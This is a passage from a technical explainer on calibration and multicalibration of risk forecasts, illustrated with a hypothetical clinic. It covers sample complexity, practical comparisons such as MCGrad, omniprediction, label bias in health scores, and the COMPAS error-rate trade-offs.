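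Large gaps are worth correcting even in small groups. The forecasts for the 20 kidney patients were 30%, which was 30 points too low. For this group, d² is 0.09 and the average of e² is 0.6 × 0.4/20 = 0.012. The correction would therefore remove most of the error, provided that the clinic had a reason to look at kidney patients before it saw the outcomes.

If the clinic searches for gaps and corrects them, some of those gaps will be due to chance. Suppose the same 1,000 patients, whose forecasts of 30% are correct, are divided at random into 20 groups of 50, and the clinic replaces each group's forecast with its observed frequency. The expected Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.2058 on these patients but rises to 0.2142 on new patients, because the corrections fit only noise.

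The algorithm makes this danger worse by reusing the same record. Each correction changes the score levels, so the next comparison depends on the results of earlier ones, and standard formulas for sampling error no longer apply. Drawing fresh patients for every correction would solve the problem but require far too many patients. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead limit the information the algorithm gets from the record. If a forecast is already close to the observed frequency, the algorithm is told only that it is close. Otherwise, it is given a frequency with a little random noise added. Their analysis borrows from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics that reveal very little about any one person. A result that hardly depends on any one patient in the record is likely to hold for other patients.

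### How many cases multicalibration takes

The number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so a million groups require about twice as many cases as a thousand.

The number of cases needed depends much more on the tolerance ε, which is the permitted error when gaps are weighted by their share of the population. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* shows that the number of cases must grow as 1/ε³ when the number of groups can increase as ε shrinks, and that some methods achieve this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. For calibration without groups, 1/ε² is enough, because a constant forecast can meet the requirement. The original multicalibration algorithm needs about 1/ε⁷ by the same measure. Halving the permitted error therefore takes 4 times as many cases for plain calibration, 8 times as many for the best multicalibration methods, and 128 times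 as many for the original one.

The proof that 1/ε³ cases are necessary uses a population with roughly 1/ε kinds of cases, whose true risks rise in small steps. It defines a few groups so that any multicalibrated forecaster must estimate nearly all of these risks accurately. Estimating one risk to within ε takes about 1/ε² cases, so estimating about 1/ε of them takes about 1/ε³. This is the worst case, and real groups may require far fewer. If the collection of groups is small and fixed, using the cells from the beginning of this section reduces the requirement to 1/ε².

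### Searching groups that nobody can list

Step 2 of the algorithm goes through every group, which isn't feasible if the collection contains every small decision tree. The algorithm can instead treat finding a group with a gap as a prediction problem. It subtracts the forecast from the outcome for each patient, then looks for a rule that separates patients for whom this difference tends to be positive from those for whom it tends to be negative. If some group in the collection has a large gap, its membership rule partly separates them.

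Theorists call the task weak agnostic learning. "Agnostic" means that no rule has to fit the data perfectly, and "weak" means that any rule clearly better than guessing will do. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that an efficient method for either multicalibration or weak agnostic learning gives an efficient method for the other. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no method can be fast for every collection of subgroups. In practice, people fit an ordinary model, such as a small decision tree, to the forecaster's errors and hope it finds any large gaps.

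Okoroafor's October 2026 algorithm uses such a search and needs about d/ε³ cases, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the collection is (the largest number of cases that its groups can split in every possible way). Earlier algorithms of this kind needed 1/ε⁷ or more. A method that could check every group would need only about 1/ε³ + d/ε² cases. With ε = 0.1 and d = 100, and ignoring constants and logarithms, such a method would need 11,000 cases, while Okoroafor's algorithm would need 100,000. Okoroafor proves that, for collections about this rich or richer, no method using a reasonable number of searches can do much better than d/ε³.

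Okoroafor also shows that for some collections, producing a multicalibrated forecaster is computationally easier than measuring the multicalibration error of someone else's forecaster, so an auditor may have a harder job than the developer.

### Models that needed no correction

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested whether multicalibration helps in practice, which was still unclear. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on five sets of tabular data, such as census and credit records. For each data set, they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups, each with at least 0.5% of the cases, and recorded the calibration error of the worst group. Correcting a model required holding back some training data that an uncorrected model could use.

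On a medical survey of about 11,000 people, the worst group's error, measured with a smoothed version of ECE, was:

| Model | No correction | Original algorithm | Newer algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.186 |
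| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

The first three models were well calibrated overall, and multicalibration gave them no statistically significant improvement. It helped the decision tree and naive Bayes, a simple method that treats all features as independent. For naive Bayes, isotonic regression did nearly as well without using group information.

With the original algorithm, every model had the same error and the same accuracy, 83.5%. The selected setting probably reserved all the data for the correction, so the model would have had no influence on the result. The uncorrected neural network was right 86.4% of the time, so the correction lowered its accuracy by 2.9 percentage points.

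The results were better for images and text. For a vision transformer used to detect cancer in tissue images, the original algorithm lowered the worst group's error from 0.07 to 0.02. For a language model used to detect toxic comments, it lowered that error from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression lowered it to 0.032. Hansen and colleagues recommended trying ordinary recalibration first, because it is fast and has no settings to tune. The multicalibration algorithms were very sensitive to their settings, and many settings produced no improvement.

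These results cover only algorithms available at the time, models with at most 90 million parameters, and the groups on the list.

### Using the forecast as a feature

MCGrad, a method from Meta, doesn't require engineers to list groups, only to name features such as age and country. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) report in *MCGRAD* that engineers often struggled to say which groups they wanted to protect.

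The method uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard technique that adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The trees take the named features and the current forecast as inputs, so a tree can split on age and then on the forecast to isolate, for example, older patients with forecasts below 20%. If outcomes in that branch are higher on average than the forecasts, the tree raises the forecasts there. The original algorithm makes the same kind of correction, but here the trees' splits determine the groups and the score levels.

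A round of corrections changes the forecasts, and the new score levels may have gaps of their own, so MCGrad starts another round with the new forecasts as a feature. It checks each round on held-out data and stops when the log loss there no longer improves. If even the first round makes the log loss worse, MCGrad keeps the original forecasts. When Tax and colleagues allowed only one round, the multicalibration error more than doubled on 6 of 11 data sets.

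They used those 11 data sets, with between 11,000 and 3.2 million cases, to compare MCGrad with three other methods. The original forecasts always came from logistic regression. The average reduction in multicalibration error was:

| Method | Automatically generated groups | Groups named in advance |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56% | 54% |
| A single round of very small trees | 12% | 51% |
| Original algorithm | 1% | 36% |
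| Isotonic regression | 10% | 16% |

MCGrad had the lowest error on 10 of the 11 data sets for the automatically generated groups, but on only 5 for the groups named in advance. The second and third methods used the list of named groups and corrected only those, so, as expected, they did little for the others. MCGrad's main advantage is that it also finds groups nobody has named. If the clinic already knows which groups it cares about, the choice of method matters less.

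Logistic regression is also easy to improve on, because it adds up the effects of the features and can't represent most interactions between them, while boosted trees can. MCGrad lowered the average log loss by 10%, which suggests that the improvement came partly from a better model. Tax and colleagues say their results contradict the finding that isotonic regression is often competitive. But both findings can be correct, because Hansen and colleagues looked at the size of the worst group's error, while the multicalibration error measures the strength of the evidence for an error. In a data set of three million people, even a small gap can produce a large multicalibration error.

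The results from Meta's live systems are harder to explain by a weak starting point. Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 27 models already in use. All were boosted trees with forecasts corrected by Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to a model's scores. In randomised comparisons on live traffic, the MCGrad version significantly outperformed the old one for 24 of the 27 models and replaced it. These comparisons measured predictive performance, mainly how well the models ranked cases, but not calibration in subgroups.

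On a second platform, Tax and colleagues compared forecasts with and without MCGrad for 120 models in one period and 65 in a later one. In each period, the ordinary ECE improved for 86% of the models, and the median model's ECE fell by more than half. But in the second period, the ECE rose by at least 26% for about a tenth of the models, and a measure of ranking fell by at least 5% for about a tenth. When they looked into some of the failures from the first period, they mostly found mistakes in how engineers had set up the data, such as using training and test cases from clearly different populations.

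Tax and colleagues acknowledge that MCGrad can make forecasts worse if the population changes after the correction. The check on held-back data can't prevent this, because the held-back cases come from the same population as the training cases.

### Methods and comparisons from 2026

In *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) explain why methods like MCGrad succeed and what they require. If the trees can only raise or lower the forecasts of a whole group, the final forecasts are right on average in each group, as with the clinic's repeated corrections for age and marker. If the trees can also restrict a correction to a range of forecasts, the final forecasts are multicalibrated after rounding. They prove that some rounding is necessary, because otherwise nearly every case could have its own forecast.

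Older algorithms round the forecasts before every correction, and a poor choice of interval can make the forecasts worse each time. Rounding once at the end lets users choose the intervals after all the corrections. This does not necessarily reduce the amount of data needed, because the trees have to be more flexible and therefore need more cases.

Ye and Li find that further rounds of correction keep reducing the gaps in the audited groups but eventually increase the error on new cases. They recommend early stopping, as in MCGrad. Their theory also covers a benefit of multicalibration when the population changes. For example, a second clinic might have the same risks in each of the four groups and the same share of patients with the marker at each age, but half its patients might be older. The marker-only forecasts of 15% and 65% would be too low at that clinic, since 24% and 80% of the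 patients given them, respectively, would go to hospital. The corrected forecasts would still be right. This works only if the populations differ in ways that the corrections took into account. If the risk itself changed among older patients with the marker, the corrected forecasts would be wrong too.

O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, object that all these corrections rely on observed frequencies, which are unreliable in small groups. They show that non-white people are more exposed to this problem in a well-known set of US census records, where 37% of them belong to groups of at most 25 people with identical recorded features, compared with 9% of white people.

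Their own method predicts "yes" or "no" only if the answer is statistically compatible with the records of every group the person belongs to, and otherwise abstains. In the groups for which it made a prediction, it was more accurate than a decision tree, a neural network and a multicalibration method on three data sets, but abstaining on difficult cases makes high accuracy easier to reach. One of their reasons for abstaining also doesn't apply to probability forecasts. If exactly half of 100 identical people have the outcome, a forecast of 50% is defensible for all of them, while neither "yes" nor "no" is.

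### Whether to correct, retrain or collect more data

A correction makes most sense when the gap is large, the group has enough patients to estimate it, and the clinic can't change the forecaster, perhaps because it bought the model from a company. The clinic can first try ordinary recalibration and measure the groups again. If large gaps remain, it can use a multicalibration method and test the result on patients whose data weren't used in either step.

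If the clinic can retrain the model, that is often a better use of its data than correcting the forecasts. Giving the marker-only forecaster access to age would achieve the same as the four corrections, and the model could then use age together with any other features. In Hansen and colleagues' experiments, reusing the training data for the correction usually brought no benefit and sometimes raised the worst group's error by 0.05 to 0.1, so the data usually has to be divided between training and correction. When they used separate data, neural networks trained on mortgage records had the lowest worst-group error with 40% of the data reserved for the correction, but accuracy was highest, by about 2%, with only 10% reserved.

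There is also a theoretical reason to expect good models to need few corrections. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, consider groups that a small neural network with k nodes could recognise. Suppose the best network with n nodes has a large gap in such a group. Adding the small network and a correction to it would give a network with about n + k nodes and a noticeably lower squared error. The squared error lies between 0 and 1, so it can't drop noticeably at many sizes. The best network must therefore already be multicalibrated for these groups at all but a limited number of sizes.

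The theorem applies to the network with the lowest possible error over the whole population. Real training uses limited data and may not find that network, and Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that fairness follows automatically. Their result does suggest that when an audit finds a large gap in a group that is easy to recognise, a somewhat better model was possible, which is a reason to investigate where the current one falls short.

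Neither retraining nor correction can do much if the group is tiny or if nobody recorded the feature that defines it. The clinic then needs more data, and it helps to collect them from the groups with the fewest records. A thousand more patients drawn at random would include only about 20 with the kidney disease, while a specialist hospital might supply hundreds.

The clinic may have many patients but not know their outcomes. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, show how to estimate and correct gaps from such incomplete records. Suppose the clinic has one sample of patients who are known to have gone to hospital and another of patients in general, without outcomes. It knows the base rate is 30%. If 15% of the first sample are older patients without the marker, then 0.30 × 0.15 = 4.5% of all patients belong to this group and go to hospital.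 The group makes up 10% of the general sample, so its risk is 45%, and the marker-only forecast of 15% is 30 points too low. This estimate depends on the base rate. If the clinic believed the base rate was 20%, it would estimate the group's risk at 30% and correct only half of the error.

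## What calibration in every tested subgroup still leaves open

The clinic's age-only forecaster passes a calibration test in both age groups. It forecasts 20% for every younger patient and 70% for every older patient, and those are the shares of each group who go to hospital. But its forecast is constant within each group, so a younger patient with the marker, whose true risk is 50%, gets the same 20% forecast as one without it, whose true risk is 10%.

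A forecast can therefore be calibrated in every tested subgroup and still give everyone within a subgroup the same probability. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that their lender could make this mistake unintentionally. An algorithm that maximises returns may fit wealthier communities closely, because more money is at stake there, but give everyone in a poorer community that community's average probability of repaying. Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, call this algorithmic stereotyping.

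### Leaving out information on purpose

A lender can also do this deliberately. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, compare it to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. In their example, a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants bases its forecasts on address and ignores income and credit history.

Suppose applicants with a steady income default 10% of the time and others 50% of the time, whatever their race or address. In the north of the city 90% of applicants have a steady income, so 14% default. In the south only half do, so 30% default. A bank that uses each neighbourhood's default rate as its forecast, and lends when the forecast is below 20%, lends to everyone in the north and nobody in the south. If most Black applicants live in the south, the bank turns most of them away, including many whose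 risk is only 10%. The forecasts still pass a calibration test by race, because Black and White applicants in the same neighbourhood default equally often.

The bank loses money this way because it refuses good customers in the south and accepts bad ones in the north. Corbett-Davies and Goel treat that lost profit as the sign of discrimination. They add that an inexperienced designer who forgets an important feature can produce the same forecasts without ill will.

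An audit that also grouped applicants by income would reveal the bank's errors, because southern applicants with a steady income get a forecast of 30% but default only 10% of the time. An auditor who receives only addresses, races, forecasts and outcomes cannot run that test. It helps to ask which features the forecaster could have used, as well as which it used.

Leaving out a protected feature can also be harmful. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that women are usually less likely to commit a violent crime than men with comparable records, so a score that ignores gender overstates women's risk. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use separate scores for women and men for this reason. An audit by gender would reveal this error, unlike the bank's error.

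### When enough groups force low losses

The obvious remedy is to test more groups. The age-only forecaster fails the calibration test once patients with the marker are tested as a group. If the collection of groups is rich enough, calibration in all of them guarantees useful forecasts. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) proves a result of this kind.

An omnipredictor is a forecaster defined relative to two collections: rules that choose an action from the recorded features, such as "treat everyone with the marker", and losses that different users might have. For every one of these losses, a user who sees only the forecasts can do nearly as well as the best rule in the collection for that loss by acting as if each forecast were the true risk. Plain calibration guarantees much less, only that no relabelling of the forecaster's own forecasts would do better.

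The theorem has three conditions:

- At each score level, the forecast equals the observed frequency, and the rules' actions are nearly unrelated to the outcome. The measure of relatedness is the covariance, whose absolute value, averaged over the levels, may be at most α for any rule.
- The loss is convex in the action, so a compromise between two actions never has a higher loss than the average of the two.
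- The loss changes by at most B when the action changes by one unit.

The user's expected loss is then at most 2αB above that of the best rule. (A few losses, such as the exponential loss, need a small extra allowance.)

The reason is that if a rule's actions at one score level are unrelated to the outcome, the rule gains nothing by treating the cases there differently. By convexity, it could take its average action for all of them at almost no extra loss. But the best single action for the whole level is the one the forecast recommends.

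The age-only forecaster violates the first condition. Among younger patients, 25% have the marker and 20% go to hospital, so 5% would do both if the two were unrelated. The actual figure is 12.5%, which gives a covariance of 0.075. The covariance among older patients is 0.125, and the weighted average is 0.085. If treatment is 0.4 times as bad as a hospital stay, B is 0.6. By the theorem, the loss from using the age-only forecaster can then exceed the loss from treating everyone with the marker by at most 2 × 0.085 × 0.6 = 0.102 per patient, or 102 for the whole clinic. The actual difference is 15, since the total loss is 240 with the forecaster and 225 with the rule of treating everyone with the marker.

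The guarantee covers only the rules in the collection. If none of them uses the marker, the age-only forecaster satisfies the guarantee. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues give an example in which even a constant forecast does. Three yes-or-no features are independent, and each is "yes" half the time. The event happens exactly when the number of "yes" answers is even, so anyone who knows this pattern and all three answers can predict the event with certainty. But given only one or two of the answers, the chance of the event is still 50%. A constant forecast of 50% is therefore perfectly calibrated in all 19 groups defined by fixing at most two features. It also passes the test for every weighted sum of the three features.

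Predicting the event whenever at least two answers are "yes" is right three times out of four, which easily beats this forecast. The theorem covers weighted sums, but it does not extend to rules like this one, which compare a weighted sum with a threshold. Adding "at least two yes answers" as a group would reveal the forecast's error, since the event happens in 75% of those cases.

### What a rich collection costs

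Multicalibration requires many cases, as the previous section described, and a method that can find groups with gaps. Gopalan, Kim and colleagues note that the number of cases needed grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes, which makes full multicalibration impractical for more than a few outcomes. They propose weaker versions that need far fewer cases. One of them still guarantees a squared error about as low as that of any rule in the collection.

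Omniprediction is less demanding than multicalibration. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) notes that the original route through multicalibration is known to be demanding. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes a later theorem that requires only ordinary calibration and multiaccuracy. Multiaccuracy means that the average forecast is right in each group, without checking each score level separately. The theorem also covers losses that are not convex. The tests must then depend on the losses as well as the rules, and in the example with three features they would include the group that exposes the constant forecast.

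In *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, Noarov and Roth (2026) put the number of cases needed for omniprediction with an error of ε at about 1/ε², multiplied by the logarithm of the number of tests, compared with 1/ε³ for multicalibration. With ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 cases instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Someone who mainly wants forecasts that support good decisions can therefore aim for omniprediction directly, but forecasts that mean the same thing in every group still require multicalibration and its larger number of cases.

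Until that paper, the methods with the best rates for multicalibration produced randomised forecasters, so two identical patients could get different forecasts. Noarov and Roth use a small example to show why one cannot simply fix the random choices in advance. Half the patients are certain to go to hospital and the other half certain not to. The forecaster gives the first kind 2/3 with probability 2/3 and 1/3 otherwise, and gives the second kind 1/3 with probability 2/3 and 2/3 otherwise. Among patients with a forecast of 1/3, exactly a third go to hospital, and among those with a forecast of 2/3, two thirds do. But if all patients of the same kind get the same forecast, either 1/3 or 2/3, the calibration error is at least 1/6.

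They solve this by estimating the risk of each combination of features as precisely as the record allows. Fixing the random choice then does little harm, because common combinations get a narrow range of permitted forecasts, and rare ones get a wide range but affect few cases. The resulting forecaster gives identical patients the same forecast and, apart from logarithmic factors, needs no more cases than a randomising one.

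### Calibrated for the wrong outcome

None of these guarantees helps if the recorded outcome is not the one that matters for the decision. Suppose that 40% of patients in each of two districts become seriously ill. In the district with a hospital, three quarters of the seriously ill patients are admitted, and in a remote district only half are. Forecasts of 30% and 20% are then perfectly calibrated for hospital stays in both districts. A clinic that uses them to decide who needs help will give patients in the remote district lower priority, although they are just as likely to become seriously ill.

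*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reports a real case of this. The commercial score behind Modenesi and colleagues' synthetic data predicted a patient's medical costs, and health systems used it to choose patients for a programme of extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores, costs and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, and compared Black and White patients with the same score.

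Black and White patients with the same score had about the same costs, so the score was calibrated for the costs it predicted, but the Black patients were sicker. Among patients above the 97th percentile of the score, whom the hospital automatically considered for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. This gap arose because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

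Calibration tests on costs would not have revealed this error, no matter how many subgroups they covered. The researchers found it because they had a second outcome to compare with, and often there isn't one. Corbett-Davies and Goel discuss scores that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. The records contain only arrests and convictions, and police arrest Black and White people who commit the same minor offence at different rates. A score that is calibrated for arrests may then overstate how often Black defendants reoffend. Designers often predict arrests for violent crime instead because they believe these are less biased, but calibration data cannot confirm this assumption about policing.

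### Calibration and equal error rates

Even when the outcome to predict is well chosen, a forecaster calibrated in every group can make different kinds of mistakes in different groups. In 2016 this became a public dispute over COMPAS, a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica examined defendants in Broward County, Florida, and reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been labelled high risk. Defenders of the score replied that it was calibrated for both races, and that among defendants labelled high risk, about the same share of each race reoffended.

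Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings follow from a difference in base rates. Three numbers describe the labels in each group. Precision is the share of flagged people for whom the event happens. Sensitivity is the share of people with the event whom the label flags. The false-positive rate is the share of people without the event whom it flags anyway. If b is the group's base rate, then

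false-positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − precision)/precision × sensitivity.

If precision and sensitivity are the same in two groups but the base rates are not, the false-positive rates must differ. The table shows this for base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, with precision and sensitivity both equal to 0.6:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Event happens | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged | 50 | 20 |
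| Flagged, and event happens | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged, but no event | 20 | 8 |
| False-positive rate | 20/50 = 0.4 | 8/80 = 0.1 |

In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable at any cutoff that gave both groups equal precision.

Chouldechova points out that equal precision is a different requirement from calibration. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for calibration itself in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They require calibration in each group and two kinds of balance: the average forecast must be the same in both groups among people with the event, and also among people without it. All three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

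A short calculation explains this. Let x be the average forecast for people without the event and y the average for people with it. Because the forecasts are calibrated in the group, their overall average is the base rate b, so (1 − b)x + by = b, or

(1 − b)x = b(1 − y).

If x and y are the same in both groups, this equation gives the same b for both, unless x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. When the base rates are equal, the constant forecaster always meets all three conditions.

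The conflict depends on which quantities one wants to equalise. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, derive conditions under which calibrated scores can have equal error rates at a given threshold, and report removing the error-rate differences for COMPAS while keeping it calibrated. For example, suppose that in both groups from the table the label flags 60% of people with the event and 10% of those without it. In group A, 30 of the 35 flagged people have the event, as do 20 of the other 65, so the calibrated forecasts are 86% and 31%. In group B, they are 60% and 10%. With a threshold of 50%, the two groups have equal error rates. But the precision differs, at 86% against 60%, and so does the average forecast for people without the event, at 36% against 15%.

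Chouldechova gives a reason to object to unequal error rates. If defendants labelled high risk spend 30 days longer in jail than others, and the false-positive rate is 0.4 in group A and 0.1 in group B, then people in group A who would not have reoffended spend 9 more days in jail, on average, than such people in group B. They spend those extra days in jail whatever the statistical cause of the unequal rates.

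Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use an artificial example to argue that such a gap need not indicate discrimination. A year in advance, a forecaster gives each of ten winter days an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in another. It rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor complains that its sunny days got much more pessimistic forecasts than the other city's, though they were just as sunny. But nobody could have known a year ahead which days would be sunny, and it really did rain more often in the first city.

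Corbett-Davies and Goel add that forcing false-positive rates to be equal can hurt both groups. They estimated the risk of violent reoffending in Broward County and supposed that society wants to detain defendants whose risk is above 25%. The least harmful way to equalise the rates would be to detain White defendants whose risk is above 17% and Black defendants whose risk is above 31%. Courts would then detain some White defendants of fairly low risk and release some Black defendants of higher risk, whose victims would often come from Black communities. Courts could also equalise the rates, though it would help nobody, by making the forecasts for Black defendants so much less accurate that they were barely better than chance.

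These arguments convincingly show that a gap does not prove bias. They are a weaker defence of any particular forecaster, because the rain example assumes that no better forecast was possible. In the clinic, the age-only forecaster gives an average forecast of 20% to younger patients who stay out of hospital and 70% to older ones. For the forecaster who knows the true risk, the averages are 16% and 49%. Ignoring the marker accounts for about a third of the gap, and the rest would remain even with the best forecasts that the clinic's records allow. The arguments also do not help if the recorded base rates are distorted, as those from arrest records may be.

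### Passing many tests without prior knowledge

The tests so far involved a fixed population. Foster and Vohra showed that when cases arrive one after another, a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can achieve calibration on any sequence by randomising. Such a forecaster can also pass tests on many subsequences. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra (2003) proved in *Calibration with Many Checking Rules* that for any list of rules for selecting cases, even an infinite one, some randomised procedure is calibrated in the long run on every subsequence those rules select.

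The forecaster needs to know the rules that define the tested subgroups. If it rains every other day, a forecaster tested only on the whole sequence can forecast 50% forever. One who must also pass on odd days and on even days has to move towards 0% on the dry days and 100% on the wet ones. The forecaster starts with no knowledge of the weather but learns what the tests require. Passing many tests therefore shows that the forecasts reflect the patterns these rules can pick out, but not whether they reflect any others.

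Gupta and colleagues made such procedures efficient for overlapping groups of people. Their algorithm receives each patient's features before making a forecast and the outcome afterwards. When the error for each combination of group and score level is weighted by that combination's share of all cases, the largest weighted error shrinks roughly as √(log G / T) for G groups and T patients. Ignoring constants, that is about 2.6 percentage points for 1,000 groups and 10,000 patients, and 3.7 points for a million groups and the same number of patients.

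The usual calibration error, which sums the errors over all score levels, falls more slowly. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the total error in the worst group must grow as $T^{2/3}$, even with just three non-overlapping groups. Known methods achieve this rate up to logarithmic factors, so the best exponent is known for multicalibration, though not yet for plain calibration.

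In the proof, the forecaster is told each day's true chance of rain. Over a million days, the chance cycles through about 100 values between 25% and 75%, so each value occurs about 10,000 times. An honest forecaster gives the true chance as the forecast. By luck alone, the number of rainy days at each value typically differs from the expected number by about 40. These differences add up to about 4,000 days over all the values, or 0.4 percentage points per forecast.

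A forecaster judged only on overall calibration might reduce this error by shifting some forecasts so that surpluses and deficits cancel. The three groups prevent this by separating the days when the forecast is well above the true chance, the days when it is well below, and all other days. Within each of the first two groups, the errors point in the same direction, so they don't cancel. The forecaster must therefore keep most forecasts close to the true chance and accept the random error in the third group.

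These groups depend on the forecast itself. With a small, fixed number of groups that depend only on recorded features, one can run a separate forecaster for each combination of groups, and the exponent is no worse than for plain calibration. But *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* shows that the rate is again $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, if the number of such groups may grow slowly with the length of the sequence. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* finds the same rate for random draws from a fixed population, which is surprising because plain calibration is much easier with random draws than on an arbitrary sequence.

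### When the population changes

Most forecasters don't learn from each outcome. A clinic tests a model once and then uses it for years on patients who may differ from those in the test.

The second clinic in the previous section showed that a different mix of patients can make forecasts wrong even if the risk for each combination of age and marker stays the same. This can also happen within a group that passed the calibration test, if risk varies among its members and the mix changes. Half of the clinic's older patients now have the marker, and the age-only forecast of 70% matches the group's average risk. If the share with the marker rises to 80%, the group's risk rises to 85%, so the forecast is 15 points too low.

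The risks can also change, for example because of a new drug, and then even the forecaster who knew the true risks is wrong. Gupta and colleagues give the example of the early stages of a pandemic, when both changes happen together as the disease spreads to new populations and doctors learn how to treat it better.

A clinic can notice a change in its mix of patients straight away by comparing new patients' features with the old records. It can detect a change in risk only from outcomes, which take a year to arrive for its hospital forecasts and ten years for a ten-year heart-risk model. Acting on the forecasts also makes the outcomes harder to interpret. Suppose the clinic correctly forecasts that 70% of older patients would go to hospital without extra care, then sends nurses to all of them and prevents half of those stays. Only 35% will go to hospital, so the forecast will look 35 points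 too high, even though it was right about what would have happened without the nurses.

Forecasters that update after every case do better, but their guarantees apply to the sequence as a whole, not to its latest part. The average error over 10,000 patients can be 2 percentage points even if the forecasts are perfect for the first 9,600 and off by 50 points for each of the last 400.
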